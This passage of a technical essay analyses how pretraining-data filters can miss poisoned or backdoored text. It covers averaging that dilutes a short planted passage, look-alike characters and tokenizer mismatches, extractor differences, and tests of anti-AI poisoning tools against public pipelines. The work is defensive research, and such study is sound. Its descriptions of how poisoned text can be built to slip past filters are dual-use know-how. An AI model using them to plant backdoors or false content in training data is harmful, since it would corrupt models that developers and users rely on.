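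Skipping a stage is much less dangerous when the pipeline discards the skipped documents, as a series of inclusion filters normally does. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a language model, estimates that running an eight-billion-parameter classifier over the whole corpus would have taken more than 200,000 GPU-hours. The developers instead used a cascade of classifiers, which kept about 95 percent of the relevant documents with less than a tenth of the compute. If a lightweight classifier wrongly rejects a document, the developer loses some good text, but a poisoned document still has to get past the heavier classifier. In an exclusion filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, a document that the lightweight test does not flag goes straight into the training set.

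Some pipelines exempt documents with good scores from other checks. *Fine PT-PT Web* tested an exemption from its rule-based filters for pages that a quality classifier rated highly, an idea taken from the earlier Nemotron-CC dataset. The exemption kept only 0.4 percent more documents, which the paper describes as a negligible benefit. This suggests that a developer worried about poisoning would lose few documents by making every document pass every check, though the loss might be larger in another corpus.

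A first test that uses little compute works well against errors that always look alike. Hugging Face found that its image-to-text model sometimes invented a paragraph when a PDF page was blank or contained only pictures. The invented text always began the same way, so the team searched for that opening and had a second model inspect only the matching pages. An attacker who learns what the first test looks for, however, has a reason to vary the poisoned text.

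Developers can check a first test by sending a random sample of the documents it lets through to the more compute-intensive classifier. In *Deep Ignorance*, the search let through about 375 million pretraining documents. A 1 percent sample would have contained 3.75 million, about 11 percent of the number the search flagged. If 250 of the documents let through were poisoned, the sample would have a 92 percent chance of including at least one, though the classifier would still have to detect it.

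## Passages outweighed by the rest of the document

A filter can read a whole document and still miss a poisoned passage in it. Most filters give each document a single score, and a short passage may barely change that score if the text around it is long and harmless.

### How averaging dilutes a passage

fastText shows this effect most clearly because its arithmetic is so simple. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, describe the steps. The program stores a vector, which is a list of numbers, for every word it knows. It looks up the vector of each word in the document and averages them all into one vector for the whole text. A linear classifier then multiplies each number in this average by a learned weight and adds up the results. A last function turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1.

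Pairs of neighboring words can also have vectors, which go into the same average. These pairs preserve a little of the word order, since "the rim bent the spoke" contains the pair "rim bent" and "the spoke bent the rim" does not. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) points out that a word occurring five times enters the average five times.

Since everything before the last function is linear, a two-way classifier in effect gives each word or pair a fixed number of points, and the document's sum is the average of those points. Suppose a passage supplies a share *p* of the words and pairs. If its points average *a* and those of the remaining text average *b*, then

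sum = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*, and score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−sum)).

An exclusion filter that removes documents scoring at least 0.5 would keep the 3,000-token bicycle guide even if someone replaced 100 of its tokens with a harmful passage. For simplicity, this example counts each token as a word. The guide's ordinary text averages −4 points, which gives a score of 0.018. The harmful passage averages +4 and would score 0.98 by itself, but it makes up only one thirtieth of the guide. The average for the whole guide therefore rises only to −3.73, and the score to 0.023. In a 200-token page whose other text also averages −4, the same passage would make up half the text and bring the score to exactly 0.5, so the filter would remove the page.

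The filter has read the passage, but the passage's effect on the score depends on its share of the document, and whoever writes the rest of the document controls that share. (Spammers took advantage of this when they padded their messages with innocent words.)

Developers still use this kind of classifier to select training data. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of filtering web text, trained fastText on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web documents, then kept the top-scoring 10 percent of a web corpus. The good examples were mostly instructions with answers and popular explanations from a Reddit forum. Using word pairs as well as single words raised two of three benchmark scores by about a point and lowered the third slightly. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) still credits the method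 with strong results at web scale. One paragraph in thirty has little influence on a document's score, but this hardly matters when the goal is to raise average quality.

Whether the rest of a document outweighs a bad passage matters more in an exclusion filter. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, describes a toxicity filter that gives each document one score and removes the 5 percent with the highest scores in each language. A long, polite page with one toxic paragraph will probably score lower than pages that are toxic throughout, and so stay in the dataset.

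Simple counts don't have this weakness. The term search that O'Brien and colleagues used flags any document with two listed terms, no matter how much harmless text surrounds them. But long documents are more likely to contain two such terms by chance.

### Combining the scores of several windows

A developer can limit the dilution by splitting each document into windows and scoring them separately. The filter then needs an aggregation rule to turn the window scores into one decision about the document.

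Suppose the filter splits the 3,000 tokens of the bicycle guide into eleven windows of about 270 tokens each. Ten of them score 0.02 for harmfulness, and the one with the planted passage scores 0.95. The mean is

(10 × 0.02 + 0.95) ÷ 11 ≈ 0.10,

far below the threshold of 0.5, so the guide passes. The classifier was nearly certain about the bad window, and the rule threw that information away. Even a score of 1 for that window would have raised the mean only to 0.11. Six of the eleven windows would have to score 0.95 before the mean reached the threshold. If the rule uses the maximum instead, the document scores 0.95 and the filter removes it.

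Lowering the threshold for the mean is a poor substitute. A threshold of 0.10 would barely catch this guide, and one more harmless window would lower the mean to 0.098 and let it through. Averaging only the three highest-scoring windows is a compromise, but it also misses the guide, with a score of 0.33.

However, using the maximum passage score isn't always stricter. In an inclusion filter, it lets one high-scoring passage admit the whole document. The table applies three rules to the same eleven scores, first as harmfulness scores and then as quality scores, with a threshold of 0.5 for both.

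| Aggregation rule | Document score | Exclusion filter | Inclusion filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.10 | Keeps the document | Removes it |
| Maximum | 0.95 | Removes it | Keeps the document |
| Minimum | 0.02 | Keeps the document | Removes it |

Hugging Face's PDF filter is lenient in this way because it uses the higher of two scores. A strict inclusion filter would judge a document by its lowest-scoring passage, which would keep out a page with nine good paragraphs and one of gibberish. But it would also reject many good documents, because most long ones have a weak stretch somewhere, such as a bibliography or a table of contents. A developer who wants both good prose and protection from planted passages is probably better off with two filters, one that averages quality scores and another that takes the maximum harm score. With the maximum, though, every extra window adds another chance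 of a false alarm.

Window size matters for the same reason as document length. A classifier that averages over a 500-word window can still overlook a 15-word sentence. Smaller windows dilute the sentence less, but they also remove context that the classifier may need. For example, whether "Loosen the spokes on the left" is good advice depends on the wheel being described.

### Giving each token its own verdict

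A developer can avoid choosing a window size by having the classifier label each token separately, using the surrounding text as context. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this approach in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by trying to keep models from learning medicine while preserving what they learned about biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, which is hard to measure in models as small as theirs.

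Rathi and Radford began with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of separate features. About 600 of these features responded to medical text. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of those features, then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one. This let them mark whole phrases such as "insert the catheter" rather than just the last word. Running the tool on an entire training set would have taken too much computation, so they used it to label several million tokens and trained a small classifier on those labels. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because either side may show whether "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program.

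They then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and treated the medical tokens in one of two ways. Loss masking leaves a flagged token in the model's input but excludes it from the loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce, so the model does not learn to predict it. Removal also replaces the token with a placeholder, so the original never reaches the model.

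The classifier also found that medical text was spread unevenly across the dataset. About 23 percent of documents had no medical tokens, about 40 percent had some but were at most 10 percent medical, and 37 percent were more than 10 percent medical. Rathi and Radford's separate document-level classifier flagged 18 percent of documents, and half of the tokens in those were medical. Removing whole documents therefore discarded as much other text as medical text, and still left medical passages in many of the documents it kept.

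A model can learn from small passages in its training documents. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, a 2019 model, picked up some basic French even though its developers trained it on English documents with only occasional French phrases.

To compare the two filters fairly, the researchers varied each one's threshold so that it removed between 3 and 50 percent of all tokens, then trained a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered dataset. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering did less damage to ability in biology. In the biggest models, token filtering also reduced medical ability far more than document filtering did. After token filtering, a 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one thirtieth after document filtering. The difference looks smaller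 on multiple-choice questions, where both methods left models near chance on two medical exams.

An independent test in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) found a smaller advantage for token removal over document filtering. It measured how much medical text a filtered model needed in later fine-tuning to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. In models of up to about one billion parameters, those trained with token removal needed 1.26 to 2.16 times as much as those trained with document filtering. In Rathi and Radford's largest model, the ratio was nearly nine. *DETER* also found slightly worse predictions on general text after token removal, but its general test set contained only documents that the document filter would have kept, which favors document filtering. Both studies support judging tokens separately, but the size of the benefit depends on the model and the measure.

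Neither study tested poisoned data, so the results may not fully transfer to it. Medical text is easy to recognize by its subject, whereas a planted false sentence about spokes uses the same vocabulary as the true sentences around it. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by flagging more tokens, but this somewhat reduced the model's general performance. A filter for poisoned data would have to miss even less than one for medical text, because an attack may need only a few hundred poisoned examples.

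However, one of their findings should make the method easier to adapt. A token classifier trained on labels for whole sentences or documents performed only slightly worse than one trained on token labels. A developer who knows which documents were poisoned, but not which words caused the damage, could still train a token classifier.

### Whether one bad sentence should condemn a document

Strict rules such as the maximum can discard a long, useful document because of one sentence, which may not even be bad. *mOSCAR* (2024), a multilingual collection of web pages with text and images, removed whole documents that contained words from a list of toxic terms. Its developers checked 1,000 of the removed documents in English and another 1,000 in French, and reported toxic content in 568. At least 43 percent of the sampled documents were therefore false alarms.

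Deleting only the poisoned passage removes the poison and keeps the rest of the document. *Dolma* (2024), an open dataset of three trillion tokens, did this for toxic text in web pages. Its developers ran two fastText classifiers on each sentence and removed those that scored above a threshold, so the surrounding text could not dilute a toxic sentence's score. A lenient threshold removed 5.5 to 7.3 percent of the text. A much stricter one removed 29 to 35 percent and generally led to better models, but the team chose the lenient one because it needed the text.

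The best evidence for keeping the surrounding text comes from OpenAI. In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) used a public language model to find short, low-probability spans, on the theory that private information would be hard to predict for a model that had not been trained on it. They fine-tuned another model on synthetic coding conversations, most of which contained an invented username, password or similar secret, and then tried to extract the secrets.

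| Treatment of flagged spans | Secrets extracted | Coding tasks solved within five tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 60.6% |
| Mask the loss on the spans | 2.3% | 66.9% |
| Drop every example with a flagged span | 2.0% | 28.0% |

Masking thus protected the secrets almost as well as deletion without measurably reducing coding ability. The comparison puts deletion at a disadvantage, though, because deletion left only 293 of 11,250 examples, which the model then saw about 77 times each, compared with twice in the other runs. If bad passages are rare and the filter seldom raises false alarms, dropping whole documents does little harm. For *Dolma*, for example, the team replaced personal details with a placeholder in web documents that had up to five of them and dropped documents with more. These documents made up about 0.02 percent of the total, and the choice between replacement and removal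 had no effect on the trained models.

Tyagi and colleagues also looked directly for poison, here useless lines that an attacker might insert into programs to influence a model. In three of four tests on one set of programs, their method found every such line, but 43 percent of the lines it flagged were legitimate. In the fourth, it found only 37.5 percent of the planted lines. It also did no better than chance at telling invented citations from real ones, because it detects improbable text and the invented citations were plausible.

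Masking the loss on a token is also a limited defense, because it stops the model from learning to predict the token but not from using it to predict what follows. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced about a tenth of the tokens in training text and measured how much worse the resulting models predicted clean text. When the replacements were plausible words, masking the loss on them did not reduce the damage, even though the researchers knew exactly which tokens had been replaced. Marking the same positions as unreliable in the model's input undid about 40 percent of the damage.

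The second function is especially important for backdoors. A poisoned example may contain a trigger followed by the behavior the attacker wants. If the filter flags only the trigger and masks its loss, the model still sees the trigger and learns to produce the behavior after it. Replacing the trigger with a placeholder keeps the model from associating the two, and masking the loss on the behavior keeps the model from learning to produce it. Removal was also harder to undo than masking in Rathi and Radford's experiments, where restoring medical ability in the largest model took more than four times as much fine-tuning after removal as after masking.

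Whether to keep the remaining text also depends on who wrote it. If a stranger left a poisoned comment under a news article, deleting only the comment keeps the good article. If the same person wrote the whole page, the passage the classifier caught may not be the only poisoned one, and dropping the page is safer.

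## Tokenization and character encoding

A filter and a language model usually have different tokenizers, so they can split the same text into different tokens. Most tokenizers keep common words whole and break rarer ones into pieces. Which words count as common depends on the text used to build the tokenizer, so a word that is one token for the language model may be four tokens for the filter.

### Three ways to split a word

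Most models use one of three families of tokenizer. Byte-pair encoding (BPE) starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighboring pieces until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. It splits new words by applying the same merges in the same order. WordPiece also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it picks the merges that make the training text most probable. It splits a word from left to right, each time taking the longest piece in its vocabulary. Unigram starts with a very large vocabulary and discards the pieces whose removal least reduces the probability of the training text. It splits a new word in the most probable way, given how often each piece occurs.

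Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025), in *TokSuite*, trained fourteen language models that had the same design and data sources but different tokenizers. One of their examples is the word "Dihydrogen":

| Family | Tokenizer | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | GPT-2 | D, ih, yd, rogen |
| WordPiece | Multilingual BERT | Di, hy, dro, gen |
| Unigram | XGLM | Di, hydro, gen |

A single typing error can completely change how a tokenizer splits a word. GPT-4o's tokenizer has one token for "doctor" but splits "doctro" into "doct" and "ro", and neither piece has any built-in connection to the original token. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that very different models got worse at nearly the same rate when whole words were removed from a text, but their results diverged when single characters were changed, because one changed character can disturb the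 token sequence more than a missing word does. A filter that handles missing words well may therefore still handle misspelled ones badly.

### Characters that look alike or do not show

The Unicode standard assigns a number to each character in nearly all of the world's writing systems. Text that looks the same to a reader can have different numbers, because some letters in different alphabets look identical and some characters are invisible. Persian writers need some of these invisible characters to control how neighboring letters join. Unicode also has separate numbers for decorative versions of ordinary letters.

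Normalization converts such variants into one standard form. The common types differ in how much they change:

| Type | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| NFC | Combines a letter and a separate accent into one character | e + accent → é |
| NFD | Separates them again | é → e + accent |
| NFKC | Does the same as NFC and also replaces many stylistic variants | m² → m2 |

None of the three merges look-alike letters from different alphabets, because they really are different letters.

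Ten of the fourteen tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues studied apply no Unicode normalization. Most keep invisible characters, but the XGLM and multilingual BERT tokenizers remove or convert them. A filter built on either of these two could read an ordinary word where a language model whose tokenizer keeps the characters gets a word with extra tokens inside it.

Some older tokenizers also replace anything they can't represent with an "unknown" marker. Multilingual BERT's tokenizer did this to a correctly spelled Turkish word meaning "the cow's", which newer models' tokenizers split into usable pieces. The classifier receives the same marker for every word replaced this way, so exchanging one such word for another can't change the score, and the words go unread even though the filter processes the whole document. An auditor can easily measure how often this happens by counting the unknown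 markers in each language.

### Why the larger model may understand more

A language model trains on trillions of words, including typing errors, forum slang and badly scanned books, so it has many chances to learn that an odd spelling and a normal one mean the same thing. A small filter has less capacity and trains on a far smaller set of labeled examples, most of which may use normal spelling.

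Language models tolerate a good deal of irregular text. When Altıntaş and colleagues replaced letters in English questions with look-alikes, their models' accuracy fell by an average of 11 percent of its original level. These models had about a billion parameters and had trained on about 100 billion tokens, far fewer than commercial models.

*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on text that was unchanged but split into tokens in random, unusual ways. The seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4 percent of its performance across 20 tests, and two other models of similar size kept 87.7 and 73.1 percent. Tolerance of unusual splits also depends on the language. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) repeated this kind of test in 27 languages and found average losses of 9.9 to 23.7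 percent for three models. Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already broke into many pieces.

Small classifiers can be much less tolerant of altered words. *TokenBreak* (Schulz, Yeung and Evans, 2025) found that their vulnerability varied with the tokenizer family, and that the Unigram models tested resisted the alterations. But a Unigram tokenizer does not solve the whole problem. In the *TokSuite* experiments, XGLM's Unigram tokenizer had a large advantage only on decorative characters, which it normalizes, and was about average on most other irregularities.

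Whether the mismatch helps an attacker depends on the kind of filter. Failing to recognize a word helps the attacker in an exclusion filter, but in an inclusion filter unfamiliar fragments usually lower a document's score. The danger is therefore greatest for exclusion filters like those of O'Brien's and Chen's teams. A list of exact terms is especially fragile because it misses any variant not on it.

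Developers can measure the mismatch in their own pipelines by taking documents that the filter catches and adding the kinds of errors that occur in their data. They can then check how many of the altered documents the filter still catches and how well the language model answers questions about them. A sharp fall in the filter's detection rate with only a small fall in the model's accuracy would be worrying. Real errors make a better test than random ones. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026), a study of errors in scanned documents, notes that artificial errors are usually spread evenly over the characters, while real scanning errors cluster in short words.

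### Irregular text is also harder to learn from

An attacker needs the language model to learn from the altered text, which is harder than getting the text past the filter. The tests above mostly show whether trained models can understand such text, and provide much less evidence about what models would learn from it in training.

The difference seems to matter, because the tolerance Zheng and colleagues measured appeared only after models had trained on instructions and answers. A base model, trained only on general text, could still recognize oddly split words and repeated them correctly 90.8 percent of the time. But it treated them as misspellings and continued the text with more errors, often producing nonsense. Irregular poison in web text might therefore partly teach a model to write irregular text, with less effect on its answers to normally written questions.

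In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) trained small BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia, one on the normal text and another on a version with the inner letters of longer words sorted alphabetically. On a set of language tests, the first model averaged 0.712 and the second 0.675. With four times as much training, the second reached 0.709, so most of the information was still there but took longer to learn. When the researchers sorted all the letters of each longer word, including the first and last, the score stayed at about 0.694 however long the model trained.

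These conditions were unusually favorable to learning because every copy of a word changed in the same way and the researchers built a new tokenizer for the changed text. Poisoned examples would be a tiny minority in a corpus of normally spelled text, and the tokenizer would not suit them. Still, needing four times as many documents might not deter an attacker. This experiment can't establish whether that ratio applies to poisoned examples, but if it did, an attack that needed 250 normal documents would need 1,000 altered ones, which is still a very small number of web pages.

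Models can also apply what they learn from irregular text to clean text. *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) describes translation models trained on Coptic verses with simulated damage, including letters replaced by similar-looking ones. These models still translated clean verses better than damaged ones. Models trained on less damage did even better on clean text, so the damage impaired learning but did not prevent it.

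Models learn almost nothing from text altered so heavily that it is random. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, trained versions of GPT-2 on data that included random tokens. When these made up 5 percent of the data, the model's prediction error on clean text rose by only 0.2 percent, and the model learned to predict the noise itself very slowly. This finding may not apply to lightly altered sentences, which keep most of their pattern, while random tokens have none to learn.

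Decorative characters fall somewhere in between. They reduced accuracy by 53 percent on average in the *TokSuite* tests. Making the model larger did not reduce the loss, which was 57, 59 and 60 percent for models of 300 million, one billion and seven billion parameters with the same tokenizer. More varied training data may help, since an existing Qwen 3 model with eight billion parameters lost 30 percent. I expect light alterations to worry developers most, because heavier ones obscure the message for the language model too.

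### Odd characters as a warning sign

Very simple programs can also detect irregular text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a report on a collection of Polish texts from before 1918, describes four quick checks for damaged words, such as looking for a digit attached to a letter. The checks flagged 1.83 percent of the words in scanned books but only 0.26 percent in a carefully transcribed collection. Because they don't depend on the meaning of the text, they may still flag a passage that confuses a classifier.

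A developer has to set the threshold carefully. At a false alarm rate of 0.26 percent, a clean 3,000-word bicycle guide would contain about eight flagged words, so a rule that rejected any document with a flagged word would discard nearly every long document.

Averaging over the whole document is too lenient because it can hide a short poisoned passage. Suppose the guide contains a 100-word poisoned passage in which the checks flag 30 words. With the usual false alarms, about 38 of the guide's 3,000 words are suspicious, or 1.3 percent, which is less than in an ordinary scanned book. Within the passage, the rate is 30 percent. The Polish pipeline filters by line because its developers found that no document was mostly noise and that discarding whole documents would waste a lot of good text. Filtering by line would also make a short poisoned passage easier to detect.

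Scanning can produce words that mix letters from two alphabets, as it did in the Uzbek documents. A rule that treats every such word as an attack would remove harmless text, and the loss would most hurt languages with few digital sources. A better approach would be to compare each document with others in the same language and from the same kind of source, then inspect the outliers.

### Filtering and training on the same text

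The main remedy is to normalize each document once, save the result, and give it to both the filter and the language model. Character variants that normalization merges then can't make the filter and the model read different text. Normalizing only the filter's copy may help the classifier recognize words, but the model would still train on the original characters.

Normalizing text before deduplication lets the pipeline find copies that differ only in their encoding. This is useful because slightly different copies of a passage still add to what a model memorizes, according to *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024).

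Leaving normalization to each tokenizer is risky. *Manacá-1B* (2026) describes a Brazilian Portuguese language model trained with a tokenizer that applied NFKC and converted capitals to lowercase. Converting the model to another software format silently removed both steps from the tokenizer. The effect was severe, but the model's average prediction error over long passages did not reveal it. The developers restored the missing steps and confirmed on five test strings that the two tokenizers agreed.

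A filtering pipeline could run a similar test on strings in every important language and type of text. A stricter check is to decode a sample of the final training tokens into text and run the filter on that. Altıntaş and colleagues decoded all the tokens that each of their models had trained on, so checking a sample should be practical.

Even after normalization, the two tokenizers can split words differently, and many misspellings and look-alike characters remain. The filter therefore still needs training on irregular text or a design that tolerates it, such as the character-based encoder that Google built for Gmail's spam filter.

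### What normalization costs

NFC normalization appears to have little downside. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) compared three pairs of models with and without it. NFC slightly improved average prediction across 31 languages in all three pairs, and in two of them the gain exceeded the normal variation between training runs.

NFKC protects against more variants but destroys information. It cut XGLM's loss on decorative characters to 11 percent, compared with an average of 53 percent across all the tokenizers. But it turns 10⁶ (a million) into 106, and the result doesn't show which number the author meant. A model trained only on normalized text can't learn to write the original notation.

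Normalization can damage code when it also changes whitespace. XGLM's tokenizer reduces tabs, line breaks and repeated spaces to a single space, but Python uses indentation to group instructions, so the program may no longer run or may do something else. Some programs also contain unusual characters on purpose, for example to test whether other software handles them properly.

For code and mathematics, a developer can have an exclusion filter score both the original document and a normalized copy, and train on the original only if both pass. This preserves the notation, but it doubles the filtering for those documents and may cause more false alarms. The pipeline can also record how much normalization changed each document, so that someone can inspect the ones that changed most.

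Rules that suit English can damage other scripts. Removing all invisible characters would delete some that Persian spelling requires. Converting every language to Latin letters is more drastic. *One Script Instead of Hundreds?* (2026) reports that models trained on Latin transcriptions scored 74.6 for Chinese and 72.2 for Japanese, compared with 78.4 and 74.9 for models trained on the native scripts, although the tokenizer settings also differed.

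Normalization rules written for a particular script can help. *PrahokBART* (2025), a report on a model for Khmer, found that normalization removed ambiguous encodings and made the text more predictable. In *Multilingual Tokenization through the Lens of Indian Languages* (2025), such rules changed up to 6 percent of unique words and slightly but consistently reduced the number of tokens per word. However, someone who knows each script has to write and test the rules.

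Some developers repair damaged text with a language model. *Common Corpus* (2025), a large open collection of training text, includes such a tool for scanned documents. The tool usually stays close to the source, but on badly damaged pages it may rewrite the text and occasionally repeats words. The filter should therefore run after the repair.

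## Formatting and text extraction

The saved HTML of the bicycle page contains paragraphs of advice, a table of spoke tensions, a menu, dozens of links and some readers' comments. An extractor selects which of these to keep as text, and every later filter reads only that text. Switching extractors can therefore change whether the same page passes the same filters and enters a dataset.

### What different extractors keep

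The crudest method renders the full page as text, including its menus and links. Extractors try to keep only the main content. FineWeb's developers chose the extractor Trafilatura, which discards a lot, and the DataComp-LM team chose Resiliparse, which is faster and keeps more. In *WCXB* (2026), a benchmark of extractors, Resiliparse captured 74.5 percent of the passages it should have kept and Trafilatura captured 69.5 percent, but Resiliparse also let through 22.8 percent of the unwanted snippets, while Trafilatura let through 6.6 percent. In *FLUX* (2026), a report on a data pipeline, Resiliparse produced 279 billion tokens from a set of crawl files and Trafilatura produced 137 billion from the same files.

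In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of extractor affects later filters. They ran the same web pages through three extractors (Resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText) and applied the DataComp-LM filters to each version. Of all the pages that passed the filters, 61 percent passed with only one extractor. Models trained on the resulting datasets scored about equally well on standard language tests, so a developer watching only those scores would not notice that the datasets contained largely different pages.

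The extractors also treat structured text differently. jusText usually deletes tables, Trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of cells, and Resiliparse sometimes merges columns. When Li and colleagues added pages with tables to the training data, models trained on Resiliparse's version answered 11.9 percent of questions about tables correctly, compared with 3.7 percent for Trafilatura's and 1.6 percent for jusText's. Trafilatura can also strip the line breaks and indentation from code.

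These differences let unscored text into the training data only when a developer scores one extraction and trains on another. Resiliparse, for example, kept most of the comments that Graf and colleagues planted. If a developer trained on its output but scored the output of an extractor that drops comments, the model would learn from comments that the filter had not read.

Li and colleagues recommend combining the sets of pages that pass filtering with each extractor, which yielded up to 71 percent more tokens with no loss in benchmark scores. This is attractive when good text is scarce, but it gives every page three chances to pass, the same weakness as an inclusion filter that takes the maximum of several scores. A developer using this method should at least train on the extraction that passed and run any exclusion filter on that version too.

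### Three tools, four pipelines

*Anti-AI in the Wild* provides the most detailed evidence on how filters respond to format. Zhang and colleagues followed the output of three tools that website owners use against AI crawlers.

Poison Fountain sends crawlers faulty text and code, and it produces a new document for every request. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that its operators regard machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and want to damage it. Nepenthes and Iocaine are tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages, mainly to waste their time. Nepenthes fills its pages with Markov text, which a program produces by repeatedly choosing a next word that followed the previous words somewhere in a source text. Short stretches look plausible, but the whole makes no sense. Iocaine's pages have titles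 and links but no article.

Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain in August 2026. Of these, 968 were text and 1,003 were code. They set aside the other 29 as mixed or unreadable. They also generated 2,000 Iocaine pages and 4,000 Nepenthes pages, half of them based on old books and half on web text.

Three people independently checked 322 documents produced by Poison Fountain by hand, looking for false facts, broken logic, and nonexistent or misused programming functions. They found at least one defect in 66.5 percent of the code files and 69.6 percent of the texts. Their agreement was 0.92 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The defects included a baseball team that does not exist and a program with two branches swapped.

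The researchers ran everything through their own reproductions of four public pipelines. Three are for web text:

- FineWeb's pipeline uses Trafilatura, then language identification, general quality rules written for a 2021 language model called Gopher, most of the rules from an older dataset called C4, and rules of its own.
- C4's pipeline, in this reproduction, renders the full page and then checks the language, individual lines and a list of blocked words.
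- The DataComp-LM pipeline uses Resiliparse, a set of quality rules and a learned classifier.

The fourth pipeline prepared source code for the StarCoder2 models. All four also remove duplicates. All four are public, and commercial developers' private pipelines may contain checks that these lack.

For comparison, the team also tested unfiltered web pages and code, documents from finished datasets, and genuine technical documentation. They included the documentation because most of Poison Fountain's text imitates that genre. The survival rate of poisoned documents means little without the rate for honest documents of the same kind.

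### Faulty code passes like real code

StarCoder2's pipeline kept 93.6 percent of the Poison Fountain code and 95.0 percent of raw code from GitHub. With samples of this size, the difference could be due to chance. Among the hand-checked files that passed, 65.2 percent were defective, almost the same share as before filtering.

*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes rules for removing files that are extremely long, have enormously long lines, contain few letters, hold encoded data or look machine-generated. These rules are a sensible way to exclude data files found in code repositories. But a program with two branches swapped has the same length and proportion of letters as the correct version, so the rules would not catch the change.

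Some stricter automatic checks would not have helped either. 99.7 percent of the Poison Fountain code was syntactically valid. 3.0 percent of it tried to load a software component that the researchers could not find, compared with 10.0 percent of the files in a curated code dataset. A rule against missing components would therefore have removed a larger share of the real code than of the poison.

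This result depends on the large assumption that someone uploads Poison Fountain's code to code repositories, where StarCoder2's data come from. Poison Fountain itself delivers the code through web pages, but at least one tool already automates such uploads.

### Why text survival varied so much

The results for text look much less uniform:

| Documents | FineWeb | C4 | DataComp-LM |
|---|---|---|---|
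| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, from books | 5.6% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Nepenthes, from web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Documents already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |

FineWeb's rules removed a larger share of Poison Fountain text than of ordinary English web pages, and C4's removed about the same share of each. Of the ordinary pages that passed the language test, FineWeb's pipeline kept 33.2 percent and C4's kept 46.8 percent. Poison Fountain text had a higher overall pass rate than ordinary pages in both pipelines, mostly because only 28 percent of the ordinary pages were in English.

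FineWeb's stricter result came mostly from one Gopher rule that does not check for errors. The rule caused 97.2 percent of the removals of Poison Fountain text. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists it among the Gopher rules, and it requires more than 80 percent of the words on a page to contain a letter. Technical documentation often fails this test because it is full of numbers and symbols. FineWeb's pipeline kept 1.6 percent of the Poison Fountain texts written as documentation and 0.3 percent of the real documentation. C4's pipeline, which has no Gopher rules, kept about half of each.

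The protection was thus accidental and may not last. A developer who relaxes such a rule to recover good documentation will also let in poisoned text that imitates documentation.

In the DataComp-LM column, the reproduced pipeline rejected nearly everything, including almost 99 percent of the documents already in FineWeb, so its low pass rate for Poison Fountain is little evidence that it can detect poison. It kept a slightly larger share of the Nepenthes nonsense than of the FineWeb documents.

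The two tarpits, Iocaine and Nepenthes, failed to get through the pipelines for different reasons. Trafilatura found no main text in 1,999 of the 2,000 Iocaine pages, so FineWeb's pipeline had no text from them to filter. The other two extractors kept about 1,000 characters of titles and link text from a typical Iocaine page, and later rules removed nearly all of those pages. Nepenthes pages contain paragraphs, and all three extractors kept similar amounts of that text. Their nonsense text also passed almost all of the Gopher rules, because it is assembled from real prose and so has normal word lengths and plenty of common words. Each pipeline removed it with a different filter.

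Extraction mattered most for perplexity filters, which none of these pipelines includes. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and these filters reject text that is too unpredictable. When Zhang and colleagues ran one on book-based Nepenthes pages, 68.1 percent passed as raw HTML, but only 1.2 percent passed after they removed the tags. Tags are very predictable, so they had lowered the perplexity of pages whose words were hard to predict. A pipeline that filtered the raw HTML but trained the model on the extracted text would therefore have admitted a lot of nonsense. A perplexity filter would not have caught Poison Fountain, however, because its text was more predictable than FineWeb's.

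### Changing one thing at a time

A third tarpit, built by a blogger, passed the filters far more often than Nepenthes or Iocaine. FineWeb's pipeline kept 69.1 percent of the tarpit's pages in Common Crawl, and C4's kept 63.6 percent. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt its page layout, filled it with their own Markov text and changed one property of the layout or text at a time.

| Version of the page | FineWeb | C4 | DataComp-LM |
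|---|---|---|---|
| Original layout | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |
| No punctuation at the end of paragraphs | 16.4% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Shorter paragraphs | 0.3% | 17.9% | 4.4% |
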